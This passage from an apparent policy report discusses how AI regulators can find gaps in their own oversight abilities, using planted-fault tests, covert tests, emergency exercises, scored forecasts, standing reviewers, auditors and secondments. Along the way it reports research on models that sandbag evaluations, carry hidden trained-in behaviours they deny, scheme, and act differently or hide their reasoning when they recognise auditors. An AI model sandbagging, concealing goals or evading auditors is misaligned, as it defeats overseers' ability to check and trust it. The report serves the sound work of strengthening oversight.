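One of the team's tools had identified the sandbagger, but the auditors didn't trust the tool enough to rely on it. They had useful evidence but no good way to tell which evidence to believe, a gap that a list of missing skills is unlikely to include.

Neither result gives a detection rate that anyone could apply to a regulator. Shenoy and colleagues used one saboteur, and the institute used one auditing team against opponents trying to fool it. In an easier practice round, the institute's team caught one of two sandbagging models and had no false positives.

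Scores can depend just as heavily on how the testers plant the faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best additional tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but the tool helped much less on models that had learned it from examples. An authority could therefore get a misleadingly high score by choosing the easier models.

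*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes another design, in which a language model proposed 25 errors to plant in an AI-written research paper and graded them by difficulty. The researchers then removed errors that reviewers would have almost no chance of finding in the time available. Removing these errors is fair to the reviewers, but it raises their score by leaving out the errors a regulator would have most reason to worry about.

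### Using planted faults on a regulator

A planted-fault test can measure how well a regulator knows its own gaps if the regulator first predicts which faults it will miss. Suppose assessors write ten safety reports, each with a different kind of fault, and describe the ten kinds to the regulator in general terms. Staff predict that they would miss three kinds, then review the reports and miss six, including two of the three they predicted. The regulator has noticed two of its six gaps, or 33%, and has listed one gap that it doesn't have. A government could use both results to interpret the regulator's own list of gaps.

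The test would need to be larger than this to be precise. Even with 20 faults, a regulator that finds four could have a true success rate between about 6% and 44%. The test should also include some reports with no faults, because a regulator that treats every report as suspicious will catch every faulty one. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if only 1% of records were sabotaged, fewer than 2% of their auditors' alarms would be real.

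Planted faults can reveal gaps that a regulator hasn't named, because the regulator can fail to find a fault it has never heard of. But somebody has to think of the fault, so the test won't reveal blind spots that the assessors share.

Assessors should also run part of the test with the regulator's AI tools switched off. In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the faults and the human auditors 17%, although the model couldn't run experiments. The sample was small, so some of the difference could be chance. Regulators will understandably want such help, but it may weaken their own ability to check. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) model an organisation that can pay for staff practice or rely on an automated checker. With a very good checker, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors but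 stops paying for practice, so it catches only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, it catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails.

These figures come from a theoretical model, but Gan and Gan cite a real example from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, the doctors' detection rate when working without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

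### Covert tests

Analysts in the Houston programme don't know which cases are tests. Similar covert tests of airport security have found high failure rates. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In another round two years later, screeners, their equipment or their procedures reportedly failed more than half the time.

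The testers knew how screening worked and could look for its weak points, so a 96% failure rate doesn't mean that screeners would miss 96% of real weapons. But the result is hard to dismiss, because the tests took place during ordinary shifts at working checkpoints.

An AI regulator could use covert tests to check how it handles incoming reports. With a company's agreement, testers could add a fictitious incident report to the real ones and see whether anyone noticed that it was serious, how long that took and whom they told. California's staff, who may have to choose a few incident reports from many, would learn more from this than from describing their procedures. Staff who know about a test will read the planted report carefully, so an announced test would not show whether serious reports go unread.

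Covert tests carry some risk. A few senior people would have to know about the test in advance so that nobody restricted a real product over an invented fault. The law might also need to permit the false report. Frequent tests could make staff slower to believe genuine warnings.

### Rehearsing an emergency

In a simulation exercise, officials respond to an invented emergency with the powers, staff and telephone numbers they actually have. This is good at exposing gaps between organisations.

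The UK and the US had both rated themselves well prepared for a pandemic, but large exercises run by their health departments before COVID-19 revealed weaknesses that turned out to be real. In October 2016, the UK rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans and capacity could not cope with a severe one. In 2019, a US influenza exercise called Crimson Contagion revealed confusion over which federal agency was in charge and a likely shortage of protective equipment.

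Both exercises also had limits. Officials had still not acted on many of the lessons from Cygnus when COVID-19 arrived. The planners had assumed an influenza pandemic, so they gave little attention to mass testing and contact tracing. Officials could learn from the exercise that they were unprepared for influenza, but not that they needed to plan for a different kind of pandemic.

Some industries make this kind of practice routine. Gan and Gan describe the rules for American nuclear reactor operators, who must pass an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator if necessary. An operator who has worked too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Rules like these help people keep skills they seldom use, which probably include an AI regulator's emergency skills.

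For an AI regulator, the exercise might begin with a company calling on a Friday evening to say that its agents have broken into another firm's computers during a test. Officials would have to establish whether the agents were still active, which regulator was responsible and whether anyone had the power to demand the logs. In the UK, where many regulators share responsibility for AI, an afternoon's exercise could show whether two of them each expected the other to act. Officials should write the scenario with outsiders, because on their own they will choose an emergency they already know how to handle.

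### Scoring predictions

A regulator's staff can also state how likely they think various developments are and compare their answers with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an official gives a 10% chance that the next frontier model will complete a particular simulated cyber-attack. If the model fails, the official scores (0.1 − 0)², or 0.01. If it succeeds, the official scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always averages 0.25.

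The score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose seven of ten events happen. An official who gave all ten a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A colleague who gave 90% to the seven that happened and 20% to the other three scores 0.02.

The sandbagging exercise gives a real example. In the first round, the auditing team put the probabilities that the five models were sandbagging at 92%, 25%, 91%, 93% and 95%, but only the second and fourth models were. These estimates give a Brier score of 0.63, far worse than the 0.25 the team would have got by assigning 50% to every model. In the second round, its score improved to 0.45. But the rules required high confidence to win, and Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, so these scores may overstate how wrong its members' private estimates were.

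Training can improve forecasts a little. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning improved people's Brier scores by about 6 to 11% in year-long geopolitical forecasting tournaments. An improvement of that size would lower a score from 0.30 to about 0.27 or 0.28. Such brief training is worth doing, but learning to state doubts accurately doesn't teach anyone to evaluate a model.

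A bad score doesn't necessarily reveal a gap in the regulator's knowledge either, because the subject may be hard for everyone. Shenoy and colleagues asked researchers to predict the main results of six AI safety experiments before anyone ran them. About 40% of the researchers' predictions were fully right and 33% were wrong, and leading AI models did about equally well. A regulator should therefore put the same questions to outside specialists and look for those on which its own staff did much worse than the specialists.

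Forecasts only indirectly reveal gaps that staff have not named. If staff forecasts repeatedly miss in the same direction, staff may lack an idea that would have explained the results. Writing forecasts down makes the pattern visible within months, but staff still have to work out what the missing idea is.

### Australia's permanent reviewers

Australia is unusual in having set up a permanent body to assess its financial regulators. It created the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority in June 2021, after a royal commission into misconduct in banking and related industries. The authority has three part-time members and a secretariat of Treasury staff. It reviews the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices financial markets and consumer protection, and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds.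 The assessment authority can't make either regulator carry out its recommendations, as Kavanagh noted in *Financial Regulatory Assessment Authority bill passed*.

The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority's first report, *Effectiveness and Capability Review of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2022), drew on ASIC's self-assessment, interviews, and surveys of staff and stakeholders. It found ASIC generally effective and capable in the three areas it examined, but recommended that ASIC greatly improve its data and technology, deal better with stakeholders, measure its own performance better, and broaden its mix of skills.

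ASIC had already recognised a need or had plans under way in all four areas. The review may have prompted some of this, because ASIC started several projects during the review in areas the reviewers had identified. But the four recommendations mostly address named gaps, as one would expect from a method that begins with a self-assessment and asks people for their opinions.

The Financial Regulator Assessment Authority's most useful finding was that ASIC, which licenses financial firms, had no systematic way to check whether its licensing decisions were good. Only four applicants had appealed a refusal over three years, and all four had lost. This was mildly reassuring about the refusals, but firms don't appeal when they are granted a licence, so appeals can't show whether ASIC had licensed firms it should have turned away. The Authority found that 71 of 939 recent licensees had since been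 reported for misconduct, and three of those 71 became the subject of enforcement investigations. ASIC had not been tracking this figure, which is only a rough measure because a firm can go bad after a reasonable licensing decision.

A good way to look for gaps that a regulator has not identified is to ask for a number it has never collected. For example, reviewers could ask an AI regulator how many of the models it cleared later turned out to have a serious fault, and how many of those faults its tests should have caught.

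The authority also found no settled measures of a regulator's effectiveness or capability, and planned to develop some with the regulators. It intended to return to ASIC in 2023–24 to check on progress. But the government announced in its 2023–24 Budget that reviews would take place every five years instead of every two, according to the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority's *About FRAA* page. The second review, of APRA, came out after that announcement, in July 2023. The Australian Treasury's *Effectiveness and capability review of APRA* (2023) says the review acknowledged APRA's strengths and made recommendations on pension funds and on preparing for future shocks.

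Parliament passed the change in November 2025. The law also lets the authority have no members between reviews. The Australian Government (2026) argues that less frequent reviews can be more thorough, cost less and give regulators time to act on the findings. Opposition senators had wanted to remove the change from the bill. The next reviews are due by 30 June 2028, and the Financial Regulator Assessment Authority says the government will appoint a new panel before they start.

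Two years was probably too short for ASIC to rebuild its technology, so the government had a reasonable case. But an authority with no members can't follow up its recommendations, and new members will have to learn about the regulators from scratch. For AI, a five-year cycle would be nearly useless. A reviewer who examined an AI regulator at the end of 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, would not examine it again until the end of 2026.

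### Can independent auditors keep up?

Regulators could compare their own findings with those of independent AI auditors, who examine companies and their models. They could also pay auditors to repeat some of the regulators' work, as the consultants did with the Madoff examinations.

Auditors can find many problems by reviewing a written argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly working towards its own goals. The reviewers found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and unanswered objections. Two reviewers each checked every step in a different branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work.

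If two reviewers check the same material separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the faults that the first one did, so her 10 are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find, as they were in the sabotage experiment. A regulator could act as one of the two reviewers and learn something about its own ability to find faults, even if nobody knew the right answers in advance.

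It is less clear whether auditors can keep up with frontier models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing down. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, but such experts are scarce. Chiodo also said that auditors need access to people more than to documents.

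The models may also respond differently to auditors. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who they thought they were talking to. The differences were small on average, but newer models no longer revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person.

Auditors don't seem to be keeping up, and hiring alone is unlikely to change that. AI will probably do more of the auditing because it is already at least competitive with people at finding planted faults. A regulator that uses AI auditors will need its own planted-fault tests to measure how much they miss.

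### Working inside the companies

Secondments and continuous supervision bring officials closer to the work they oversee. In a secondment, an official works at a company for perhaps a year, or a company's engineer does the same at the regulator. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* gives the example of Canada, which aims to bring 50 outside leaders from technology, finance, science and other fields into its public service. In continuous supervision, the same officials follow one company all the time. American nuclear inspectors have offices at the power plants they oversee, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank groups.

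Close contact with engineers can show a regulator gaps it didn't know it had. An official who watches them investigate a strange result may discover a method that her regulator has never heard of, and can then report what it is, who knows how to do it and what it would cost. The regulator could test this by asking her to list its gaps before she joins them and again when she returns. It should also have her teach her colleagues, because von Knebel warns that temporary help can make a regulator more dependent if the regulator doesn't retain what it learns.

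The main objection is that she may bring back the company's assumptions as well as its methods. If its engineers think a certain danger is far-fetched, a year among them may persuade her too, leaving the regulator with a new blind spot. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, told Krywko that Amodei's plan for embedded auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worries that auditors who go to Friday staff drinks will find it hard to criticise their friends. The New York Fed's deference to banks before 2008 suggests that public officials face the same risk.

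The evidence on people who move between regulators and industry is mixed. According to von Knebel, some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would reward officials for competence. But other evidence suggests that commissioners who later take industry jobs become more favourable to the industry in their last year in office. Both findings could be true, since a company may value an official's record and still benefit from favourable treatment in that last year.

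Financial and nuclear regulators can limit the problem by rotating supervisors between companies every few years, making them wait before taking a job with a company they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once. Comparing companies is especially useful for finding gaps, because a supervisor who sees three companies handle a danger differently will realise that at least two of them could be wrong. A regulator could make this comparison for frontier AI because there are only a handful of companies. It would help less with an assumption that all the companies share.

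### Choosing between them

The table compares the methods. The entries are rough judgements, since nobody has tried all of these methods on the same regulator.

| Method | Cost | Time to a result | Ability to reveal unnamed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted-fault test | Moderate, mostly for designing good faults | Weeks | High, if the designers know things the regulator doesn't |
| Covert test | Moderate, plus legal and practical risks | Weeks to months | High for bad habits and neglected work |
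| Simulation exercise | Low for a discussion, high for a full rehearsal | A day or more, after months of planning | High for gaps between organisations, within the chosen scenario |
| Scored forecasts | Low | Months to a year | Low to moderate, through repeated surprises |
| Standing reviewers | Moderate | A year or more | Moderate, if they go beyond interviews and self-assessment |
| Independent AI auditors | High | Weeks to months | Moderate to high for technical gaps |
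| Secondments | Low to moderate | About a year | High for skills companies have, low for ones they lack |
| Continuous supervision | Very high | Continuous | Similar to secondments, with more risk of capture |

A small authority could start with scored forecasts and a few of the AuditBench models, which are free to download. Because its staff could look up the answers, someone outside the authority would have to choose the models and remove their names. A richer government could pay a different group to design new planted faults each time a new generation of models appears. It should publish the scores but keep the faults secret until it has finished using them.
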